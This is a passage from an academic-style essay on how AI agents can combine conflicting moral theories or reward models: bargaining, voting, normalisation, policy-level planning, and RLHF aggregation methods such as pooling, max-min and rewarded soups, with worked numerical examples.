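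Because the logarithm rises more slowly as gains grow, the agent prefers moderate gains on all theories to a large gain on one and a small gain on another. With equal credences in two theories, gains of 1.5 and 1.5 have a credence-weighted product of 1.5, while gains of 2 and 1 have a credence-weighted product of 1.41.

This caution can justify dividing a charitable budget. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine James, who is unsure whether the best charity fights poverty or helps animals. Suppose each theory's score rises linearly with the money spent on its favourite charity. Maximising expected choiceworthiness then gives everything to one charity, unless the two tie. Nash bargaining, with the worst available scores as the disagreement point, divides the money in proportion to James's credences in the two theories.

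But under the Nash solution, James could just as well toss a weighted coin and give the whole budget to the winner, because both plans have the same expected scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be as happy to toss a coin. Greaves adds that people feel just as inclined to split their money when they are uncertain about facts, but the Nash solution doesn't recommend splitting in that case.

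These are good reasons not to cite the urge to split donations as evidence for Nash bargaining, but weaker reasons to prefer expected choiceworthiness, which also rates the split and the coin toss equally when the scores rise linearly with the amount donated. A clearer difference is that Nash bargaining can prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, which violates Independence. In the published version (2024), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call it an open question which approach is better.

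### Giving each theory a share of the resources

Another way to set the disagreement point is to divide the decision-maker's money and time among her theories. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd, 2022) models each theory as an economic agent that owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to her credence in it, and can spend that share or trade with the other theories. If J has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours fighting climate change, she should divide her donations between them 60 to 40.

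The Nash solution gives the same division only if both theories are neutral about risk. Lloyd considers a health theory that scores spending by its square root. Suppose that if bargaining fails, a theory chosen at random dictates the policy. The health agent will then give up money to avoid the chance of getting nothing, and health receives only about half the budget. Lloyd sees no reason why a cautious theory should get less. Nash bargaining also excludes theories that don't rank gambles by expected score, so Lloyd uses a different rule for dividing the benefits of trade.

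Trade matters when the theories value different kinds of resources. In one of Lloyd's examples, Kathleen must decide how to use her working life and her savings. One theory gives priority to climate research by people like her, and the other to donations for global health. The climate agent can use its money to buy some of the health agent's working hours. Kathleen then does more research than she would if she divided her time by credence alone, and she gives all her spare money to health.

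Plant (2022) independently proposed a similar approach, internal bargaining, in *Wheeling and dealing*. It handles fanaticism simply, because a theory with a credence of one in a million controls only a millionth of the resources. It also limits how much Singer's view can demand. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in that view would give about a tenth of their money, perhaps a little more.

Lloyd and Plant later joined Patrick Kaczmarek to develop these ideas into what they call Moral Marketplace Theory. They use Nash's formula without credences as exponents, because the credences already determine who owns what. In their main example, one theory says that Jane should fund fertility treatment, and an equally credible one says that she should fund contraception. If f, c and m are the shares she spends on fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the theories score her donations at

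10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

Dividing the money between fertility and contraception gives each theory a score of 0, because the two programmes cancel out. Spending everything on nets gives each a score of 3, which is the Nash solution.

A choice like the trolley case has no budget to divide. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery in which the winning representative decides, and each representative's chance of winning equals the credence in its theory. Before the draw, representatives can make deals about what they will do if they win. In the double trolley case, both representatives prefer to agree on throwing the switch.

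If representatives can make separate deals, the railway theory also loses its veto. The utilitarian and deontological representatives can agree, without the railway representative's consent, that whichever of them wins will throw the switch. Switch then has a 0.99 chance of being chosen.

If the representatives can't reach a deal, the agent still chooses by lottery. In a trolley case described by Kaczmarek and colleagues, someone has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that favours pushing a man and 0.9 in one that forbids it. Under the model, there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent pushes him. One of the three collaborators finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Alternatively, they suggest that the agent could take the option with the highest probability, but this brings back majority rule whenever the representatives can't agree.

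### Objections to dividing the resources

The main argument for these approaches is that splitting donations seems right. But people also split their money when it makes little sense. Lloyd mentions investors who put four-fifths of their savings into bonds when a provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund, and four-fifths into stocks when it offers four stock funds and one bond fund. Lloyd replies that the intuition about moral uncertainty holds up better on reflection. Even so, the intuition is weak support for a general rule, especially since theories have no rights that an unequal division would violate.

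Equal shares of money also don't give theories equal influence over what matters to them. In one of Plant's cases, someone has a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which eating meat is seriously wrong and 0.6 in one that permits it. By the first theory's standard, splitting the meal 40 to 60 would be nearly as bad as eating only meat. Plant suggests that the second theory's representative could agree to a salad in return for more charity work later. That representative could also use its larger share of credence to insist on meat, but Plant thinks this would usually be unwise because it would lose the other representative's cooperation in future.

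Moral learning can also give a representative a reason to oppose it, even though the agent wants to find out what is right. If studying philosophy would probably move the agent's credences in two theories from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.5 each, the first theory's representative would gain resources and the second's would lose them. Lloyd tries to solve this by letting the representatives disagree about how the study would change the credences. Each is certain of its own theory, so each could expect honest inquiry to favour that theory and be willing to spend resources on it.

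### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman tested a competitive version of the idea in 2021. Their method, Nash voting, takes its name from Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. It doesn't use the Nash bargaining solution, and the theories can't make binding agreements. It works as follows:

1. Each theory has a learned voting policy and receives the same voting budget at the start of an episode.
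2. At every step, each voting policy assigns a positive or negative vote to every available action.
3. The agent multiplies the votes by its credences and takes the action with the highest total.
4. Each theory pays for the size of its votes. If it tries to spend more than it has left, the agent scales its votes down to fit.
5. Training adjusts each voting policy to maximise its own theory's total score, given how the others vote.

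In the ordinary trolley problem, with one person on the side track, the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the main track. This was because each theory did best by spending its whole budget on the action it preferred, even if the preference was slight.

Ecoffet and Lehman then put two trolley problems in each episode without renewing the budgets. The number of people in the second problem was unknown during the first. A theory could now benefit from saving votes when little was at stake, and the first decision came to depend somewhat on the number of people in danger.

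In the double trolley case, the agent chose Push or Nothing and almost never Switch, because the theory with the higher credence had no reason to compromise. Suppose each theory has a budget of 1 and each vote, for or against, uses one unit. With a credence of 0.6, utilitarianism can give Push a weighted vote of 0.6. Deontology has a weighted vote of only 0.4, which it can use to lower Push's total or raise another option's. Either way, Push stays ahead by at least 0.2, so utilitarianism doesn't risk losing the vote. Bostrom's imaginary lottery would have created that risk.

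Uncertainty about the opponent partly restored it. In another experiment, Ecoffet and Lehman randomly assigned each voter one of three theories during training: utilitarianism, deontology, or an altered deontology that scored Push at −1, Switch at −4 and Nothing at 0. When they tested utilitarianism against ordinary deontology, the agent sometimes threw the switch.

Training was often unstable, and in some cases there may be no stable equilibrium. Deducting the absolute size of each vote from a theory's budget worked better than deducting its square, although researchers who design voting systems generally prefer the square. Adding the doomsday option changed the agent's choices under variance voting but not under Nash voting. However, competing players can reach an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another outcome, so Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting can choose dominated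 actions. They also worry, but didn't test, that a theory could learn to create emergencies for its rivals to make them use up their votes. They blamed tactical voting for Nash voting's indifference to stakes and failure to compromise, and designed variance voting to make each theory's votes match its actual scores.

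## Should theories be combined at each choice or over the whole policy?

Nash voting took account of the stakes only when one budget had to cover two choices, and other rules also give different results depending on whether the agent applies them to each choice separately or to several choices together. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and knows it will face these two choices, with scores given as (first theory, second theory):

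| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | (10, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0.95) |
| Second choice | (1, 0) | (0, 10) | (0.95, 1) |

If the agent equalises the theories' ranges within each choice, A and B both average 0.5 in the first choice and C averages (0.1 + 0.95)/2 = 0.525, so the agent picks C. The second choice is a mirror image of the first, so the agent picks C again, for a total of (1.95, 1.95). Taking A and then B would have given (10, 10), more than five times as much on both theories.

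The problem arises because the exchange rate between the theories changes from one choice to the next. One unit on the second theory counts as ten units on the first theory in the first choice, but as only a tenth of a unit in the second choice. Equalising the theories' variances within each choice changes the rate almost as much, from about 9.8 to 0.1, and also selects C twice. Any constant rate between about 0.11 and 9.4 would select A and then B. A constant rate outside that range would select other options, but their total would never be dominated, because the agent would still be maximising one weighted sum across both choices.

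Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects that Lockhart's rule, which combines theories at each choice, can lead to a dominated course of action. An agent that picks arbitrarily among undominated options can also end up taking a dominated course, but Lockhart's rule can require the agent to take one.

### Why Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory

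My Favourite Theory uses no exchange rate, so it can't apply an inconsistent one. Gustafsson and Torpman counted among its advantages that it doesn't lead agents in circles that leave them worse off. But Gustafsson (2022) shows in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the rule can still produce a dominated policy.

The agent starts with equal credence in two theories. It knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not which one. Reading the paper will raise the agent's credence in that theory to, say, 0.6. The agent will then face one of two choices, depending on which theory the paper supports.

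| The paper supports | One-sided option | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| First theory | (5, 1) | (4, 4) |
| Second theory | (1, 5) | (4, 4) |

My Favourite Theory selects the one-sided option in both cases. If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the paper supports it, so this policy has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 by that theory's standard. The expected score is the same for the second theory. Always choosing the compromise would score 4 on both.

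My Favourite Option, the Borda rule, equal range and equal variance all fail in the same way if the agent applies them to each choice separately. When there are only two options and two theories that disagree, each rule follows the more credible theory.

Gustafsson gives a second version of the case because it may seem contrived that the available options depend on which theory the paper supports. In this version, a coin flip decides whether the one-sided option scores (7, 1) or (1, 7), and the compromise always scores (6, 6). My Favourite Theory now takes the one-sided option only when it scores 7 on the theory that the paper supports. With the same change in credence, this policy scores 5.3 on both theories, which is still worse than the 6 from always compromising.

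The agent could avoid the loss by making a plan before reading the paper and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that the agent would then be ignoring new moral evidence, and that there is no reason to let its judgement at one earlier moment govern its later choices. The agent could instead normalise across all the options it might have faced, but its choice would then depend on options it can no longer reach, which he also finds implausible.

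A constant exchange rate avoids both problems. Suppose one unit on the second theory counts as k units on the first. The agent then takes the one-sided option after an argument for the first theory only if k is below 0.5, and after an argument for the second only if k is above 2. No value of k meets both conditions, so the agent never does both. Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness might be the best approach even if the exchange rate is arbitrary.

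This is a good reason for designers to settle on one rate, though it doesn't determine which one. Broad normalisation can provide a rate, because it measures each theory's variance over a fixed set of situations. Gustafsson objects to basing that set on the agent's prior credences, since what an agent should do now shouldn't depend on what it used to believe. The objection is weaker for a machine, because its designers have to choose a starting point anyway.

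### Bargaining over one choice or many

Bargaining also gives worse results when the agent takes one choice at a time. In the case with options A, B and C, suppose a randomly chosen theory dictates the outcome if bargaining fails. The Nash solution to the first choice alone is a lottery between A and C worth about (5.13, 0.51). The second choice gives the same values in reverse order, so the total is about (5.65, 5.65). If the representatives bargain over both choices together, they agree on A and then B, for a total of (10, 10).

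Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with higher stakes. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and commonsense morality.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Fund help for homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

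The first score in each pair is utilitarian. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing one person but gives much more weight to extinction risk, while commonsense morality slightly favours helping homeless people but gives much more weight to not killing. If Jenny bargains over each issue separately, she tosses a fair coin for each, and her expected scores are (0, 0). If she bargains over both together, she follows each theory on the issue to which it gives more weight, so she funds the work on extinction risk and lets the two people die, for scores of (9, 9).

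The widest possible bargain would cover every choice Jenny will ever make, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider completely impractical. Any narrower grouping is arbitrary, so a usable method should give much the same answer however she groups her choices. They criticise Nash bargaining for failing to do this, and say that maximising expected choiceworthiness has no directly comparable problem when the moral issues are separable. That is true if the exchange rate is constant, but not if the agent normalises within each choice, as the totals of (1.95, 1.95) and (10, 10) show.

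### When people bring their own factual beliefs

So far, the agent has used its own factual beliefs to evaluate every policy. If it serves several people, they may disagree about the facts as well as about what matters. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each scores getting the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green.

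Neither of them cares about the colour, but they can bet on it. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both expect to do better with the bet.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that no fixed weighting of Alice's and Bob's scores makes the robot adopt this policy. Whatever the cake's colour, Bob gets all of it if Alice's weight is below 1/3, and Alice gets all of it if her weight is above 2/3. Between those values the robot splits the cake. Breaking the ties at 1/3 and 2/3 by colour doesn't produce the policy either.

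The robot's weights therefore have to change with what it observes. Write o for the robot's observations so far and a for its actions. When policies can be randomised, a policy is undominated by the two people's own standards only if, at every step, it maximises

w₁ P₁(o | a) E₁[U₁] + w₂ P₂(o | a) E₂[U₂]

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. Pⱼ(o | a) is the probability that person j's beliefs gave to those observations, and Eⱼ[Uⱼ] is the score that person j now expects. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, against 20 for splitting it. When people share the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal, which leaves the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem.

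Desai and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world with two goals. One person wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed a fifth of its moves failed because the ground was icy. In a world without ice, the robot first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. By then, the second person's relative weight had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, of its starting value. In an icy world, the robot's first move failed. The first person had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero at once and the robot went to goal 2.

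The person who loses the bet may want to back out. Desai and colleagues measured how much reward the losing person still expected as the robot moved. In the world without ice, the second person's expected reward stayed high until the robot turned, then fell sharply. The approach also assumes that people know one another's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Alice might become less confident after learning that Bob expected a green cake.

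In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Silviu Pitis points out that the bet can also be a poor policy if the robot knows more than the people it serves. If the robot already knows the cake is red, it knows the bet will give Alice 30 and Bob nothing, while splitting the cake would give each of them 20. Pitis suggests first trying to reconcile people's beliefs.

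This seems right for ethical theories too. Someone who correctly predicts that the ground isn't icy gives us no reason to think that goal 1 is more worth reaching. A morally uncertain agent should change its credences only when it gets evidence about which theory is true. Shifting weights make more sense as a contract between people who insist on keeping their own beliefs.

### Theories that discount the future differently

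Pitis also shows what goes wrong if an agent keeps its weights fixed when its objectives discount the future at different rates. The example is an agent that can work or play each day. Playing scores 0.5 on one objective, which halves the value of each further day of delay. Working scores 0.3 on the other, which multiplies it by 0.9. Adding up the two totals gives:

| Plan | Combined total |
|---|---|
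| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But if it repeats the calculation tomorrow with the same weights, it plays again. It never starts working, so it ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. When objectives have different discount rates, no overall ranking with fixed weights can meet all four of these conditions: it orders lotteries by expected score, it ranks two lotteries equally whenever every objective does, it gives each objective some influence, and the agent's preferences today about what to do tomorrow always match the preferences it will have tomorrow.

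To see why, suppose two plans starting tomorrow are equally good on the first objective but not on the second. The overall preference between them can depend only on the second objective, so the overall ranking must discount at that objective's rate. By the same argument with the objectives swapped, it must also discount at the first objective's rate, which is impossible if the two rates differ.

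The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor at every step. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Another day of play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent starts working. This makes the combined reward for playing depend on what has already happened, although neither objective's own reward does. The agent needs to store only one extra number per objective.

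For ethical theories, this makes the starting date matter, because the theory that discounts the future more heavily keeps losing weight over time. Two identical robots, one switched on ten days before the other, could make different choices in the same situation.

Pitis also worries that the first day's preferences would govern the agent forever, and suggests letting their influence fade. In one simulation, the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. If it sticks to the first day's preferences, it plays once and then works forever, which scores 3.200 by the first day's standard. If its old weights fade by a tenth at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day. Allowing for later preferences in this way lowers the score by only about 3 percent, to 3.105.

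### What planning over the whole policy requires

To combine theories over a whole policy, an agent needs some idea of which choices it will face later. In the case with options A, B and C, taking A first scores poorly on the second theory if the second choice never comes. If it comes with probability q, the plan to take A and then B has expected scores of (10, 10q), while the plan to take C both times has (1 + 0.95q, 0.95 + q). The first plan is better on both theories if q is above about 0.11, so even a rough forecast can be enough.

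Some methods also require the agent to commit to its later choices. Suppose the agent takes A as part of a wide bargain, then equalises the theories' ranges again when it reaches the second choice. It will take C, for a total of (10.95, 1), which leaves the second theory with almost nothing in return for its loss in the first choice. An agent with a constant exchange rate of 1 has no reason to reconsider, because B is also its best option in the second choice taken alone.

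The remaining difficulty is computation. Twenty choices with three options each allow about 3.5 billion plans. If earlier choices don't affect later ones, an agent with a constant exchange rate between theories can find the best plan by comparing the three options at each choice separately. The Nash product can't be maximised one choice at a time, although a planner that can randomise could approach the solution by solving a series of weighted-sum problems.

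Designers could therefore set an exchange rate once, before deployment, by broad normalisation or a wide bargain over simulated choices, and have the machine plan with that rate from then on. If the simulated choices were unrealistic, some theories might have far more influence than the designers intended, but the machine still wouldn't choose a dominated policy.

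## How are conflicting reward models combined in training language models?

Developers of language models already have to turn several conflicting scores into one policy, though they rarely describe this as moral uncertainty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show people pairs of responses and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score, and then train the language model to write high-scoring responses. The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximises

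E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. KL measures how far π has moved from the starting model π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving.

A standard reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), and predicts that someone will prefer y to y′ with odds of e^(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) to 1. A gap of 1 therefore means odds of about 2.7 to 1. People's comparisons of responses determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. The unit of reward reflects how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how much is at stake.

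Reward models can conflict because they represent different people, different criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or different ethical theories. They can also conflict because one of them is inaccurate.

### Pooling everyone's comparisons

The simplest method is to put all the comparisons in one dataset and train a single reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when something that affects people's answers, such as who is answering, is missing from the data. They proved that the model then ranks responses by their Borda count,

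B(a) = (1/n) Σ_b P(a preferred to b),

where n is the number of possible responses. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. If 60 percent of annotators judged the double trolley case as the utilitarian does and 40 percent as the deontologist does, the reward model would give Push the highest score.

Like any Borda count, this one ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose mentioning the grants makes 80 percent of users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20 percent better off by 20 units each. The average gain is 3.2 units per user, but the trained chatbot will tend to leave the grants out. More data wouldn't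 help, because in this model a comparison shows which response someone prefers but not by how much.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had judged half the pairs of responses by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They used prompts designed to trick chatbots to measure how often each model scored a harmful response higher than a safe one. They also measured how often each model's scores matched people's judgments about which response was more helpful.

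| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both, unlabelled | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The last column comes from a second kind of reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each response. The column gives the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain, so a low value is a sign of hidden disagreement. In one version, judging each response by the bottom 1 percent of its range cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1 to 13.4 percent without reducing agreement on helpfulness. This method is close to judging each response by the criterion it does worst on.

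*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility users can lose when their preferences are pooled. It uses the worst-case ratio of the best attainable average utility to the average utility that a training method achieves. The ratio depends on t, which describes how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, keeps the ratio to about t/2, and no method can do better. For standard RLHF, the ratio is at least about t, and with the penalty for moving away from the starting model it can grow exponentially or without limit, depending on which pairs people compare. The practical importance of these worst cases is disputed. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a follow-up by Oko and colleagues, which describes RLHF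 in its title as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

### Adding up separate rewards

If developers know which person or criterion each comparison came from, they can train separate reward models and maximise

E[w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

This is the planner's weighted sum with an added penalty, and someone has to choose the weights. The penalty makes the best policy a lottery, in which the probability of each response is proportional to

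π₀(y | x) exp(Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(x, y)/β).

In the double trolley case, suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, β is 1, and the starting model chooses each option equally often. Switch has the highest weighted sum, but the trained model chooses it only 64 percent of the time and pushes the man 35 percent of the time. Developers who object to moral lotteries would have to lower β or have the model always give its most probable response.

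Developers can also use the formula to preview a set of weights. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, trained one small language model for correct answers to mathematics problems and another for answer length. They combined the two models' output probabilities instead of training a new model on the weighted sum. For comparison, they also trained a model directly for each of three weightings. The combination came within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained model's accuracy and 15 tokens (pieces of words) of its average length, while the closer of the two original models could be off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens. The researchers haven't tested whether such previews reveal rare failures.

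Even carefully chosen weights may have little effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Under a standard training method, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard test by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. The model learned to keep answers short at almost any weight because this is much easier than getting them right.

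### Normalising each reward

The standard method in that experiment generates a group of responses to each prompt, adds up each response's rewards, and reinforces the responses whose totals are above the group's average. Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward within the group before adding. Response y then gets

Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ(x, y) − μᵢ)/σᵢ,

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of reward i over the group. This is the formula for equal variance, with sampled responses as the options and weights in place of credences.

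They compared the two methods on a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Correct answers | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| Add, then normalise | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| Normalise, then add | 29.4% | 6.5% |

Normalising each reward first kept almost all of the model's accuracy while making its answers much shorter. In a separate test on using software tools, normalising raised accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 percent, averaged over five runs.

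However, this is narrow normalisation, so the relative weight of correctness and length changes from one prompt to the next. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem. Eight are correct, and one of those is the only answer that is too long. It scores 0.97 for correctness and −3.75 for length, a total of −2.78. A short wrong answer scores −0.97 + 0.25 = −0.72, so training favours it over the long correct one. If half the answers had been too long, the two would have tied. Liu and colleagues' results show that the method can work well in practice, but developers who use it don't control how much correctness the model gives up for brevity on a given prompt.

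### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, introduced an objective that aims for fairness between groups of people. With one reward model r_g for each group g, the developer looks for the policy that maximises

min over g of E[r_g(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

If nobody has recorded the groups, an algorithm can infer them. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains the models, and repeats. Each step of training then improves the policy for the group with the lowest score.

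Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 60 people, split evenly between two sets of preferences, and to judge the results. The max-min model beat the original model in 57.5 percent of comparisons by the first group's standard and 60.0 percent by the second's. A model trained on a single pooled reward won 56.0 and 52.0 percent. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the pooled model won 55.1 percent by the majority's standard and 45.1 percent by the minority's, so the minority was worse off than before training.

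The rule compares groups' levels of reward, which their choices don't reveal. In the double trolley case, it selects Switch, because the lower of the two theories' scores is −4 for Push, −2 for Switch and −10 for Nothing. Adding 10 to every utilitarian score doesn't change the theory, but it changes the lower scores to −4, −1 and 0, so the rule selects Nothing instead. Developers therefore need a common reference point, such as each group's satisfaction with the starting model, and must still assume that the groups' units are comparable.

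Max-min training also works poorly for small groups. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the earlier experiments with different group sizes and found that the minority had to make up about 20 percent of the population before max-min training served it roughly as well as the majority. Smaller minorities supplied too little data to train an accurate reward model. They propose using everyone's data to learn the features that all groups care about, and learning only the weights on those features separately for each group.

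They tested this on school mathematics problems, with a majority that wanted brief answers and a minority that wanted step-by-step explanations. When the minority was 5 percent of the population, sharing features raised its average score from 0.137 to 0.288, compared with 0.415 for training on the true rewards. But when the minority was 20 percent, sharing features lowered its score from 0.296 to 0.270, so the method seems to help mainly when a group has too little data of its own.

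### Giving one reward priority

Developers may think that no gain in helpfulness justifies a serious harm. They can then maximise one reward subject to a minimum on another:

maximise E[r₁(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[r₂(x, y)] ≥ c.

Constraining r₂ requires a threshold c instead of a weight. But when policies can be randomised, the solution generally also maximises r₁ + λr₂ for some λ that depends on c, so choosing c indirectly sets an exchange rate between the two rewards.

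Liu and colleagues tested a related method, in which a response earns the second reward only if it does well enough on the first. Their model got credit for a short answer only if it was also correct. With each reward normalised separately, accuracy on the hard mathematics test rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect than before.

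For a single answer, this is a lexicographic rule with correctness first, but the priority is weaker for a whole policy. With equal weights and no normalisation, a model that is always correct but never brief receives an average reward of 1. A model that is correct 60 percent of the time and always brief receives 0.6 for correctness and 0.6 for brevity, a total of 1.2, so training would favour the less accurate model.

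### Leaving the trade-off to the user

Training on several rewards at once is expensive and can be unstable, as *MPO* (2025) points out, and developers who want to offer many trade-offs have to repeat it for each one. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, found a cheaper way to approximate a Pareto set. They trained one copy of a language model on each reward and then averaged the copies' parameters:

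θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ,

where θᵢ is the full list of parameters of the copy trained on reward i, and the λᵢ sum to 1. A user can change the λᵢ without any further training.

They tested averaging on summaries written by a model with 7 billion parameters, using two reward models, and compared it with training a separate model for each weighting of the rewards. They measured the gap between each method's Pareto front and an ideal point, so lower numbers are better. Averaging did worse on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). Averaging works because the copies start from the same model and stay close to it, and it fails for networks trained from scratch.

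Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give a simple example in which averaging goes wrong. A model has two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). Averaging those parameters gives (2, 0), but the equally weighted sum of the rewards is highest at (2, −0.6). The averaged model scores (−2, −5). It isn't in the Pareto set, because a model at (1.6, −0.26) scores higher on both rewards, at about (−1.95, −4.15).

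Xie and colleagues therefore train each copy on a mixture of the rewards, such as 60 percent of one and 40 percent of the other, and adjust the averaging to match. In a test that traded helpfulness against harmlessness, this raised the hypervolume from 1.06 to 1.24.

Rame and colleagues argue that leaving the choice until after training makes the trade-offs more transparent and means that engineers no longer decide them. This is convincing when the choice affects only the user, as with the length of a summary, but much less so for harmlessness, because a user who gives it less weight may put other people at risk.

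### Disagreement, uncertainty and error

These formulas treat a reward model the same way whether it represents a minority group, an ethical theory or a badly measured criterion, though the reasons for giving it weight are very different in each case.

People who disagree can have a claim to fair treatment whether or not their views are correct. Low-income students should hear about grants because they need the money, and their small numbers don't weaken that claim. Max-min is a reasonable rule here, although it can make everyone else much worse off for a small gain to the worst-off group.

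Theories have no such claim, and max-min is a bad rule for them because it ignores credences. If the trolley agent had any credence in the theory that tampering with railway equipment is terribly wrong, that theory's −10,000 would be Switch's lowest score, and an agent following max-min would push the man.

If two reward models are supposed to measure the same thing and disagree, at least one is wrong. Developers should collect more data or rely more on the accurate one, and they don't need to consider fairness or credences in moral theories. Pooling works well for this kind of measurement error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, pooling ranks responses by their average utility if the hidden influences are independent random noise with the same distribution for every response.

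Developers may not know which problem they have. An r² of 0.53 shows that something is missing from the data, but the cause could be a second criterion, a group with different values or careless annotators. Recording who made each comparison, and by what standard, would help to tell these explanations apart.

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained separate language models for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They divided each model's scores by their standard deviation and added the results, giving the three theories equal credence because a survey had found that philosophers support them in roughly equal numbers. The combined judgements agreed to some extent with commonsense morality.

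Equal credences are a reasonable response to uncertainty about the theories, but the scores are doubtful. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that the people who labelled the utilitarian data rated only the well-being of the person described, not of everyone affected. The deontological model estimates the probability that an act is permissible. Takeshita and colleagues recognise that this probability doesn't measure choiceworthiness, so they treat deontology as an ordinal theory and turn its ranking into Borda scores before normalising. But even the ranking can mislead, since an act may rank higher only because the model is more confident that it is permissible.

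### Using social choice openly

In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should use social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. Since training on pooled feedback already amounts to a voting rule, it seems better to choose the rule deliberately.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, object that this can't replace moral reasoning. Developers still have to make moral decisions about who gets a say, how to measure their judgements and which rule to use. One of their examples is whether a platform should remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. The picture is an important historical record, but it shows a child in distress, and she is still alive. If the platform polled its users, it would still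 have to decide whether her wishes should count for more than theirs.

This is a good objection to treating a vote as morally neutral, but not to voting itself. If developers state their rule and their reasons for it, others can criticize both. Such criticism is harder when the rule is a side effect of pooling data.

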